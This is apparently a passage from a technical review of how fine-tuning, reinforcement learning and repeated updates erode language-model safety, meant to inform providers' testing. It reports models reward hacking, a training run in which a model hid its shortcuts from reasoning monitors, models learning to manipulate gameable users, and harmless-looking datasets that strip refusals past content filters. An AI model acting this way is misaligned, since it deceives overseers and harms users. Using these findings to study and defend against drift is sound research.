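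Results in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Springer, Lee and colleagues, undermine the second hope. The team fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on several data sets, and a judge scored the models' replies to AdvBench prompts for harmfulness, from 1 to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 everyday instructions | 2.68 | 1.31 |
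| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Llama would appear slightly less robust than Qwen in a test that used only the harmful examples, but training on mathematics problems would leave Llama unchanged and make Qwen far more harmful. The order also reversed under full fine-tuning. Elicitation distances measured with harmful data can therefore rank two models wrongly for a customer whose data is harmless.

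### When 100 examples are enough

Some of the most severe results come from *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on random samples of Alpaca and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The next table shows Llama's results and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. The step counts are calculated from the number of examples, the five passes and the batch size.

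| Training | Approximate steps | Unsafe replies | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full, 100 examples | 25 | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 1,250 | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 20 | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 785 | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning badly damaged the model's general ability. After 5,000 examples, the model scored little better than chance on MMLU, and a customer who checked its quality would probably have rejected it. The full runs used two and a half times the learning rate recommended for Llama-2 and less than a sixth of the recommended batch size. Qi and colleagues had already found that such changes make the damage worse. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying for a safety case because the model remained useful. It lost only about 3 points on MMLU, while its rate of unsafe replies rose sevenfold.

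Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection against full fine-tuning. The researchers trained one version of Llama on 256 additional refusals and another on about 10,000. Neither version then gave any unsafe replies on HEx-PHI. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the first gave unsafe replies 85.7% of the time and the second 59.6%. The first version had looked safer than the original model before the customer's training, but was less safe after it.

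Other researchers have found almost no effect from similar data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion weights for 300 steps, using LoRA and 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The models' average harm scores on AdvBench ended between 1.00 and 1.13 out of 5. This fits the small effect of short LoRA training in the table. AdvBench's requests are also mostly blunt, so a model could keep refusing them after it had begun to accept subtler ones.

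### Which harmless examples do the damage?

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tested whether these losses come from a few unusual examples that push the weights directly against safety, which a provider could remove before training. Choosing examples carefully reduced the harm but did not come close to preventing it. The paper ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful data, then trained three versions of Llama on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. Unsafe replies reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random samples. A second ranking method gave 62% to 71%, and in one version the examples it ranked safest did more damage than random ones.

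Some harmless examples can still do much more damage than the average one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites He and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on 100 selected harmless examples raised the success rate of harmful requests above 70%, while 100 random ones raised it to 13%. That 13% is far below the 63% to 83% that random samples of the same size produced in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. So the number of examples is a poor measure of how much pressure fine-tuning puts on a model, even when all of them come from everyday instruction sets.

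Wang, Hu and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the differences. A model can refuse a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one. Training the model to answer such questions teaches it to comply instead of refusing, and this can carry over to requests that really are harmful. The team rewrote harmless instructions to make the model more likely to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. After 300 training steps on 1,000 of these pairs, the three models scored 2.08 to 2.82 on AdvBench, compared with 4.59 to 4.74 after training on explicitly harmful data.

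The researchers then took 100 source instructions and made four versions of the data set, each more likely to trigger a refusal than the last. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in the four versions. After 250 steps of fine-tuning on each version, its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03. The answers, number of examples and amount of training were the same each time, so the rise must come from the wording of the instructions, although each score is based on a single run.

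Raising the share of these examples in a fixed set of 1,000 from 10% to 100% also increased the proportion of replies without a refusal phrase from 11% to 94%, with most of the rise above a 70% share. Many of these replies weren't seriously harmful, since the average harm score reached only 2.47 out of 5. Adding up to 2,000 dialogue summaries or mathematics problems to the full set reduced the score to between 1.53 and 2.43.

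A computer-security firm or a toxicology laboratory could plausibly have data like this without meaning to, because its everyday questions sound dangerous. A customer might also fine-tune a model because it refuses too much. The researchers built their examples on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such data is. An automated filter flagged none of the rewritten examples, which shows that screening for harmful content won't catch such data.

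### When harmless training causes wider misbehaviour

*Position* (2026), a critique of misalignment research, tested whether training without malicious content can also cause emergent misalignment. It fine-tuned models on either unusual aesthetic preferences or scatological ones, then asked them open-ended questions. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on the scatological ones. Another group had reported a similar rate, 4.0%, after training on deliberately flawed code. These rates are low, but a customer with millions of conversations would encounter misaligned answers regularly.

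When the training data is harmful, how far misbehaviour spreads also depends on which examples are used and how they are presented. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one 5% of the bad examples misaligned a model on up to 60% of answers, compared with only 20% for a different 5%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that changing the format of the prompts, but not their content, could greatly alter the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the training responses explained an apparent change in how easily models could be misaligned again. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the models once more went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

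### Why damage might grow with the fourth power of training time

A short test would be especially misleading if damage began slowly and then accelerated. Springer and colleagues give a mathematical argument that it can. They measure safety by the log-likelihood a model assigns to ideal answers, such as refusals of harmful requests, and assume that the model starts out matching the ideal exactly. The loss of safety then equals the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on those requests. This is zero at the start and can't be negative, so a small change in the weights, Δθ, has no first-order effect. The leading term is quadratic:

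$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

The Fisher information matrix, *F*, measures how sensitive the ideal answers are to a change in each direction. Moving twice as far in a sensitive direction quadruples the penalty.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, almost all the sensitivity lies in a few directions in weight space. In a model with billions of weights, a random update would barely move the weights in those directions, which is why harmless training seems safe. Second, the first gradient of the customer's task also has little component in those directions. Third, the gradient changes as the weights move, and that change points partly in the sensitive directions, so training that starts out safe later moves the weights along them.

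A model with two weights shows how this works. Let *b* be a weight that helps with the customer's task and *s* one that affects safety, both starting at zero. Suppose the training loss is −*b* − *c* *b* *s*, where *c* is a small positive constant linking the two. If training follows the slope downhill continuously for a time *t*, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{db}{dt} = 1 + c\,s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = c\,b$$

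At the start *b* is zero, so *s* doesn't move. But *b* soon grows roughly as *t*, which makes *s* grow at a rate of about *ct* and reach *ct*²/2. If the loss of safety is ½λ*s*², where λ measures the sensitivity, then

$$\text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\frac{c\,t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda c^2}{8}\,t^4$$

With *c* = 0.02 and λ = 1, doubling the training time from *t* = 10 to *t* = 20 multiplies the drift *s* by 4, from about 1 to about 4, and the loss by 16, from 0.5 to 8.

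The general proof follows the same route. If *g* is the gradient of the customer's loss at the starting weights θ*, and ∇*g* describes how it changes as the weights move, then early in training

$$\theta(t) - \theta^{*} = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

The second condition removes nearly all of the first term in the sensitive directions. Under the third, (∇*g*)*g*, weighted by the sensitivity, has size at least γ there. The weighted drift is then at least γ*t*²/2, less small corrections, and substituting this into the quadratic formula for the loss gives at least γ²*t*⁴/8. The paper states the bound as proportional to λγ²*t*⁴. The extra λ seems unnecessary because the paper's formal definition of γ already includes the sensitivity, but the power of *t* is the same.

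### What the result does and doesn't predict

This is a lower bound, so the damage can be worse. If the first gradient already points into the sensitive directions, the drift grows in proportion to *t* and the loss in proportion to *t*². The damage then starts sooner, although doubling the training time only quadruples it.

The bound also applies only early in training, while the approximations hold. The quadratic formula for the loss leaves an error that can grow as *t*³, which is larger than *t*⁴ for very short training, so the fourth-power result holds only if that error is small. The cubic error disappears if the first gradient has no effect at all on the ideal answers, because a quantity that can't be negative can't begin with a cubic term. But the paper's second condition only requires the first gradient to have very little effect in the sensitive directions.

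Time *t* in the proof is continuous, and under plain gradient descent it corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Real fine-tuning usually uses optimisers that rescale each update, often with a changing learning rate, so doubling the steps need not double *t*. The loss in the proof also differs from a refusal rate. If a model switched from "I can't help" to "I won't help", it would be less likely to give the original answer but no less safe.

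The paper's experiments didn't measure the exponent. The researchers first used 100 safe answers to confirm that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They then calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model by putting its actual weight change into the quadratic formula. Under full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated data that damaged safety from data that did little harm. It failed on 100 Alpaca examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data, which raised Llama's harm score to 3.70 without producing a distinctive overlap score.

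Under LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harm. The researchers suspect that LoRA changes which directions are most sensitive, making measurements of the original model unreliable. This seriously limits the score's use for estimating the effect of customers' LoRA jobs. The score also can't be calculated until the change in weights is finished, so it could help evaluators decide which tuned models to test first, but they can't use it to warn a customer before training.

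Researchers could measure the exponent by saving many early checkpoints and plotting the logarithm of the lost likelihood against the logarithm of training time. A slope near 4 would support the theory, and a slope near 2 would suggest that the first gradient already affects safety. The paper calls the damage inevitable when its conditions hold, but not every model and task appears to meet them. Llama's harm score was 1.11 before LoRA training on mathematics or dialogue summaries and 1.10 after it.

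### Early jumps, plateaus and late collapses

If the fourth-power law held from step 10 to step 100, the loss would grow 10,000-fold, compared with tenfold under a linear law. Measured curves have several different shapes, so neither rule is reliable for extrapolation.

In the full fine-tuning runs of *When Safety Routing Breaks*, most of the damage came within the first 25 steps, and the rate of unsafe replies was slightly lower after fifty times as many. A short test would have caught this failure, but a fourth-power extrapolation from it would have vastly overestimated the later damage. In the LoRA runs the damage came later, and a 20-step test would have missed it entirely.

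Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found that a model's safety collapsed late in fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 examples from Dolly, making ten passes (about 6,250 steps) at a low learning rate. Throughout the run, they measured how far the weights had moved towards those of a copy trained on harmful data. Early on, this distance rose from 0 to 6, while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

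The collapse supports Springer's warning about short tests, but the movement didn't start slowly and accelerate as predicted. This doesn't directly refute the prediction, because the two teams measured different directions. The mismatch might instead mean that a model stays safe until drift passes a threshold. The pattern also varied between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing safety more evenly on Alpaca.

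In these experiments, fine-tuning on more data moved the weights somewhat further and removed most of the remaining safety. When the team raised the number of Alpaca examples about 17-fold, from 3,000 to 50,000, the final distance the weights had moved grew by only about half, from about 8 to 12, while the safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3.

Emergent misalignment can also appear early or late in fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the last safe checkpoint for models fine-tuned on insecure code ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, depending on the model and the random seed. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task by then. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared when they had learned only about 39% of the task, so stopping early would have left out most of what the customer wanted the model to learn.

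Different behaviours can also change at different times. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint, found that false statements rose early in medical fine-tuning and malicious traits followed 18 to 22 checkpoints later. In mathematics fine-tuning, false statements rose but malicious traits never appeared. An early rise in one behaviour is a reason to keep testing, but it doesn't reliably predict a rise in another. In one experiment by Wang, Hu and colleagues, a model became more willing to answer harmful requests early in training and then largely recovered. Evaluators therefore need to test at the full length of the customer's planned run and at several earlier points.

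### Predicting the damage before training

Model size is the simplest candidate predictor, but the evidence conflicts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested GPT-4o and 12 open models and found that larger models became more misaligned after training on insecure code (correlation 0.67) and on medical advice (0.90). For code, the relationship depended mainly on models above 200 billion weights, and only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared eight open models across 13 data sets and found no clear relationship with size.

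A model's internal activations before fine-tuning can help predict how safe its answers will be afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning and projected them onto 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression to predict the safety of the fine-tuned model's answers to each question from the squared projections. The regression explained between 22% and 52% of the variation among questions and reduced the typical error by 3 to 7.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with guessing the average.

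The regression helps predict which questions a fine-tuned model will answer badly, but not how much damage a new data set will do. The researchers needed scores from an already fine-tuned model to fit it. After a few similar fine-tuning jobs, an evaluator could use it to choose revealing test questions. The researchers tested only LoRA and examined one layer at a time.

Attempts to score the training data have had mixed results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the model before fine-tuning to calculate a geometric score for each example, in order to rank data sets by how much misalignment they would cause. The two most damaging sets didn't rank above the harmless control.

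Wang, Zhang and colleagues ranked examples within a data set more successfully. Their score compares the weight update an example would cause with two directions in the weights, one towards a model trained on harmful data and the other towards a model trained for safety. They sorted Dolly into five groups of 1,000 examples, from riskiest to safest, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. The rates of unsafe replies were 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3%. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two data sets and two versions of the score, and in 10 of them the rate fell from each group to the next.

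Older scoring methods did much worse. On the same model and data, one based on gradients gave rates of 3%, 29%, 39%, 22% and 16%, so the group it rated riskiest was the safest. *DataShield* (2026) also reports separating high-risk from low-risk examples by measuring how far each example shifts activations towards compliance.

The ranking by Wang, Zhang and colleagues carried over between models better than the amount of damage did. Using scores from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, the order of the groups held in both the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. However, fine-tuning on the riskiest group led to unsafe replies 55% of the time in the 14-billion version and 29% in the 32-billion version. A provider could therefore use a small model to find the examples that most need attention, but would have to fine-tune the large model to learn how much harm they do.

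A simpler approach is to count how many of the customer's questions the model refuses before fine-tuning. That rate tracked the damage in the four matched data sets from Wang, Hu and colleagues. But in another of their experiments, which inserted alarming words into harmless instructions, the rank correlation between initial refusals and later harm was 0.10 across nine variants. When the words always appeared in the same place, the model could learn to ignore them there and keep its other refusals. High refusal rates on harmless training data are a warning sign, but a provider can't use them to predict how much damage fine-tuning will do.

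### What a fine-tuning service can check

A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model by uploading examples, without handling its weights. Stanford HAI (2024), a research institute, argues in a policy brief that this brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the provider still runs the training, so it can see the data, the number of steps and the learning rate, and it can test the result before the customer uses it.

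Screening the data is the weakest of these controls. OpenAI screened uploads in 2023, but according to Qi and colleagues, its screening flagged none of the 100 explicitly harmful examples they used. A stricter filter could have caught those, since GPT-4 gave all of them the worst grade for harmfulness. No filter the team tried flagged a set of ten innocuous-looking conversations that taught the model a new, obedient identity. After ten passes through these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 87% of harmful requests with replies that received the worst grade.

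Providers can also mix safety examples into every fine-tuning job. When Qi and colleagues added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. Adding 1,000 did not reduce it further (22.1%), and both rates were well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

Repair afterwards seems more effective, at least on the tested requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe replies back to 0% in a model fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000. Simply making the model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training. Fine-tuning had apparently left the model able to recognise harmful requests but disrupted the step from recognition to refusal. However,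 refusals can return while an earlier change to the weights remains, as in the experiments by Glass and colleagues, so a provider should also retest the repaired model's resistance to further training.

Lowering the learning rate can also limit misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code at 3% of the default rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. The researchers tried only one reduced rate, so a provider might find a better one for a particular fine-tuning job.

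A provider could estimate how far its customers' fine-tuning moves the model by running the same safety tests on a sample of their tuned models and recording the settings of each job. Because the margin depends on the most damaging jobs, the sample should include models tuned with the longest runs, the highest learning rates and the requests that the original model most often refuses.

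## How far do later reinforcement learning and repeated updates move a model?

On-policy reinforcement learning usually changes a model's untargeted behaviour much less than SFT does. It can still make a bad behaviour much more common if that behaviour earns reward and the model already produces it occasionally. Developers may apply hundreds of small updates in a year, and it is unclear whether these add up to a large drift.

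### What reinforcement learning can reinforce

A few supervised fine-tuning examples can teach a model to say something it would never have said, but on-policy reinforcement learning can only raise the probability of outputs that the model has produced itself. If each output shows a behaviour with probability *p*, *n* outputs contain it about *pn* times. With *p* = 10⁻⁶, a run of 10⁵ outputs contains the behaviour 0.1 times on average and has about a 90% chance of never containing it. A run of 10⁸ outputs contains it about 100 times.

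If a behaviour doesn't appear in *n* independent outputs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. A tester who saw no bad outputs in 100,000 could rule out only rates above about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a training run of 100 million outputs would contain about 3,000 bad ones.

The count *pn* is valid only if *p* stays fixed, but training changes *p*. Suppose the reward favours the behaviour, and its probability doubles with every million outputs. Starting from one in a million, the probability would reach about 0.1% after 10 million outputs, and the behaviour would be common after 20 million. If the reward penalises the behaviour, the first few appearances make later ones rarer. An evaluator who knows only the length of the run can't tell which will happen.

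A single rare output can also have a large effect. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares their rewards. If one of five answers earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The successful answer then gets a weight of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each of the others gets −0.5, so the one success counts as much as the four failures combined. If all five earn the same reward, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

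The rate *p* also varies between prompts. A model that cheats once in a million replies overall might cheat once in a hundred on programming tasks it can't solve. An average over all of Composer's work could have hidden the invalid commands it issued on hard tasks. A tester should measure *p* on the kinds of prompts the later training will use.

### When safety training limits the damage

Safety training should help by making harmful outputs too rare to reinforce. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this on 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The models talked to simulated users as therapy chatbots, as general assistants giving advice on risky habits, and as assistants discussing politics. A separate model predicted how satisfied each user would be, and training used the prediction as the reward. Half the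 users were "gameable", the paper's term for users who rated harmful or biased answers highly, such as one who wanted an excuse to drink.

The researchers scored how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than other users, and recorded the largest gap during training. The table shows how this gap correlated with model size and with two safety benchmarks, where a higher score means a safer model.

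| Setting | Model size | Sycophancy benchmark | Jailbreak benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | −0.84 | +0.31 | −0.09 |
| Advice | +0.81 | −0.87 | +0.07 |
| Politics | +0.72 | −0.57 | +0.21 |

Larger models learned less exploitation in the therapy setting and more in the other two. In all three settings, a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its refusals, barely predicted how much exploitation it learned during reinforcement learning, though eleven models are too few to detect a weak relationship.

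To find out why the effect of size reversed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy setting. Telling the models they were therapists was enough to remove the link between size and greater exploitation. The correlation came close to the therapy result only after the researchers also described the gameable users as vulnerable and removed the differences in how the two groups of users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's desire for approval.

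In the therapy setting, the protection came from safety training and not from size alone. After training, two 7-billion-parameter models with no earlier chat or safety training became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation.

Tests before the reinforcement learning didn't reveal which models were at risk. The Qwen1.5 models with 4, 7 and 14 billion weights all started with no measurable gap, but the 4-billion model ended up more exploitative than the two smaller ones. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that a model's susceptibility depends on something deeper than its initial replies. Sample size may be a simpler part of the explanation. They drew 100 samples from each starting model, which would miss a behaviour with a 1% rate about 37% of the time. Training drew 3,000 replies, half of them to gameable users,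 so the same behaviour would appear about 15 times.

The training method also affects how much a rare output changes the model. In an earlier study with similar settings, Williams and colleagues drew 160 conversations each round and trained on the ten best and ten worst. An unusual harmful strategy could enter the training data if it scored well in just one of the 160. GRPO compares only a handful of replies to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforces what the model says fairly often. Two runs with the same number of outputs can therefore put different pressure on the same rare behaviour.

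### Reinforcement learning compared with SFT

Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that SFT bypasses the protection from safety training, but they trained only with GRPO. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods directly by training Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, with dozens of runs for each method. The GRPO reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. At similar accuracy on the new task, SFT lowered scores on unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming much more than GRPO did.

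A small example shows why. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% of the time and correct answer C 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards B and C equally, but the model produces B three times as often, so it might end up giving B 75% of the time and C 25%. An SFT data set in which every answer is C would instead take C to 100%. Both versions are always correct, but their KL divergences from the original are

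$$0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.3} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.1} \approx 0.92 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30$$

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, on-policy reinforcement learning converges to the distribution closest to the original in KL divergence among all those that always give a correct answer. The result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on which correct answers the data set contains.

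The KL divergence on the new task also predicted how much the model would forget. A single curve fit the results of both methods, explaining 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. In the classifier, changes in the weights explained 34% to 58% of the variation, and changes in the activations explained 52% to 55%. The activation results also followed a different curve for each method, so the same amount of change in the activations went with different amounts of forgetting. If language models behave similarly, an evaluator can't use the relationship between activation changes and forgetting under SFT to predict forgetting under reinforcement learning.

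The difference comes from the source of the answers, not from reinforcement learning's penalty for bad ones. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, it forgot about as little as it did with GRPO. A method that learned from other models' good and bad answers behaved like SFT. In the classifier, they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did.

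Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same main conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion weights. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in scores on the other tasks, including two tests of how models handle harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, SFT lowered the average by 28 to 39 points, depending on the training task. GRPO lowered it by 3.4 points for one training task and not at all for the other two. These averages combine safety with general ability, so they don't isolate the drop in safety.

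However, Chen and colleagues found a less regular relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52. The measure can be misleading, as it was for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one of their smaller models. SFT on the model's own correct answers to general-knowledge questions produced a KL divergence of 3.0 and lowered its scores on other tasks by 14.0 points, while reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles produced a KL divergence of 34.9 and lowered them by 0.9. Both studies found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but neither gives a dependable rule for how much less.

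Training doesn't have to be perfectly on-policy to keep most of this benefit. When Chen and colleagues generated all the SFT data from the original model, the trained model still forgot a lot. When they generated new data from the current model at the start of each pass, it forgot little or nothing. This result is encouraging for products like Composer, which learns from the recent outputs of a deployed version, though nobody has made the same comparison on such a product.

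In a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did. Reinforcement learning preserves bad properties as well as good ones. In experiments by Glass and colleagues, an edit that suppressed refusals survived RLHF almost intact, so a developer shouldn't expect later reinforcement learning to repair a model unless the reward favors the change.

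### What earlier training leaves behind

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested whether influences from early training last through a long reinforcement learning stage. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini that had finished its original training. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of fictional reports, articles and stories in which AI systems chose to behave well, and another on a similar amount in which AI systems chose to behave badly. They gave the third neither set of documents. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

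On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study by Tice and colleagues that supplied the documents, where the two kinds of training led to aligned answers about 75% and 60% of the time. The effect mostly disappeared on tests less like the documents. On the chat tests, the models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same, with two exceptions. The model trained on good examples was less willing to blackmail someone, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Average scores on agentic tasks didn't differ significantly among the three models.

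Scores on every chat test except the blackmail one improved during reinforcement learning, even though the training was for problem solving. A long run of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. But these models had no safety training to lose, so the experiment doesn't show how the same run would affect a finished assistant.

Models trained on either set of documents also had chat scores at least as high as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that simply training on text about alignment failures may have made it easier for the model to learn good behaviour later. It also raises the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising tests, in which case their scores would overstate the improvement.

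A short study by Google DeepMind suggests that reinforcement learning may play a small part in the finished Gemini model's safety. The researchers used Gemini's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data to train a model that had only been pretrained, and concluded that most safety-relevant properties came from pretraining and SFT. The result surprised them, and they warn that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

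### When cheating earns reward

Reinforcement learning is much more dangerous when a model can earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior, called reward hacking, in programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. They first taught a model about possible cheats through documents or prompts, then trained it on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on unrelated safety tests and in realistic agentic work.

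The first step made the model more likely to try cheating, so reinforcement learning had cheating attempts to reinforce. A model with no prior exposure to these tricks might have needed far more attempts to find them. A more capable model, or one that had been exposed to the same tricks elsewhere, might find them without help.

Learning to cheat need not lead to wider misbehaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues greatly reduced that misbehaviour with more varied safety training and with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but not that it is the kind of system that breaks rules. A sentence in the prompt can therefore produce quite different drift in two runs with the same number of steps and the same amount of cheating. It is also hard to derive a dose-response curve from the published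 account because, as Eshuijs and colleagues point out, it gives few details of the model or its training.

Training can also interfere with the evidence used to detect drift. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

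Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention grew from about 11 to about 46. A tester who looked only for talk of cheating would have concluded the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline in such talk.

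*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which strong penalties for misbehaviour in a model's reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. An evaluator who measures drift by reading a model's reasoning therefore needs to know whether any later training put pressure on that reasoning. Tests of the finished work provide a second measure that such a penalty doesn't directly distort.

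### Do small updates add up?

Cursor can update Composer as often as every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. If each update moved the model a distance δ in the same direction, the total would be 1,750δ. If the directions were random and independent, the typical total would be √1,750 δ, or about 42δ, and corrections would reduce it further. Updates of the same size could therefore add up to anything from negligible to very large drift over a year.

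Repeated testing won't necessarily catch a steady drift. Kaplan's test could, at best, reliably detect changes of about 3 percentage points, so it couldn't reliably detect an update that reduced aligned answers by 0.1 points. But 100 such updates would reduce aligned answers by 10 points. A developer can guard against this by comparing each new version with a fixed early version as well as with the one before it.

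*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, an Alignment Forum post by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, considers the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with the same imperfect tests. The post calls this the alignment drift hypothesis and compares it with reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model, where too many steps teach a language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Random changes might similarly lead to misalignment that a fixed set of safety tests misses, since the developers would remove visible misalignment and leave the rest.

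Drift might favour hidden misalignment because there are many more ways to be misaligned and still pass the tests than to be aligned. For this to matter, training would also have to be able to move between aligned and misaligned models without passing through one that performed badly, and it would have to favour whichever kind was more numerous. According to the paper, there were no known tests of any of these claims.

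They also built two toy models. The first simulates 10,000 agents that differ in how quickly they drift and whether their misalignment can be detected. At each step, some become misaligned, and developers replace those they detect with aligned agents that drift at rates copied from the current population. This gradually favours slow drifters. After *t* steps, most of the fast ones have gone, and the share that drifts at the next step is roughly *c*/*t* for some constant *c*. The total drift is then about

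$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} \frac{c}{k} \approx c \ln t$$

so going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds no more drift than going from 10 to 100. But if few agents drift slowly at the start, undetected misalignment can build up before the rate falls. A company that keeps updating a single model doesn't have a whole population to select from, so it may get less of this protection.

In the second toy model, training rewards alignment as measured by a detector. The model can raise its score by becoming more aligned or by making the detector overestimate its alignment, and each correction does a little of both. Over time the detector becomes useless and small pushes towards misalignment build up. The drift stops short of complete misalignment if fooling the detector lowers the model's performance enough. Google's accidental penalty is a real example of the same problem, since it reduced talk of cheating without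 reducing the cheating.

Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language models. When they fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on everyday instructions and tested whether it would break the law to protect itself, it drifted very little. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which they couldn't explain. They also mention DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning seems mostly benign even though its developers didn't train it to be harmless or honest.

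Any such experiment has to distinguish alignment drift from damage to the model. *Alignment drift*, a set of notes by one of the post's authors, recommends asking the tuned model which answer fits common-sense morality or which its developers would favour. If the model can still identify the right answer but chooses a different one, its disposition has probably changed. If it can no longer identify the right answer, the training may simply have damaged it.

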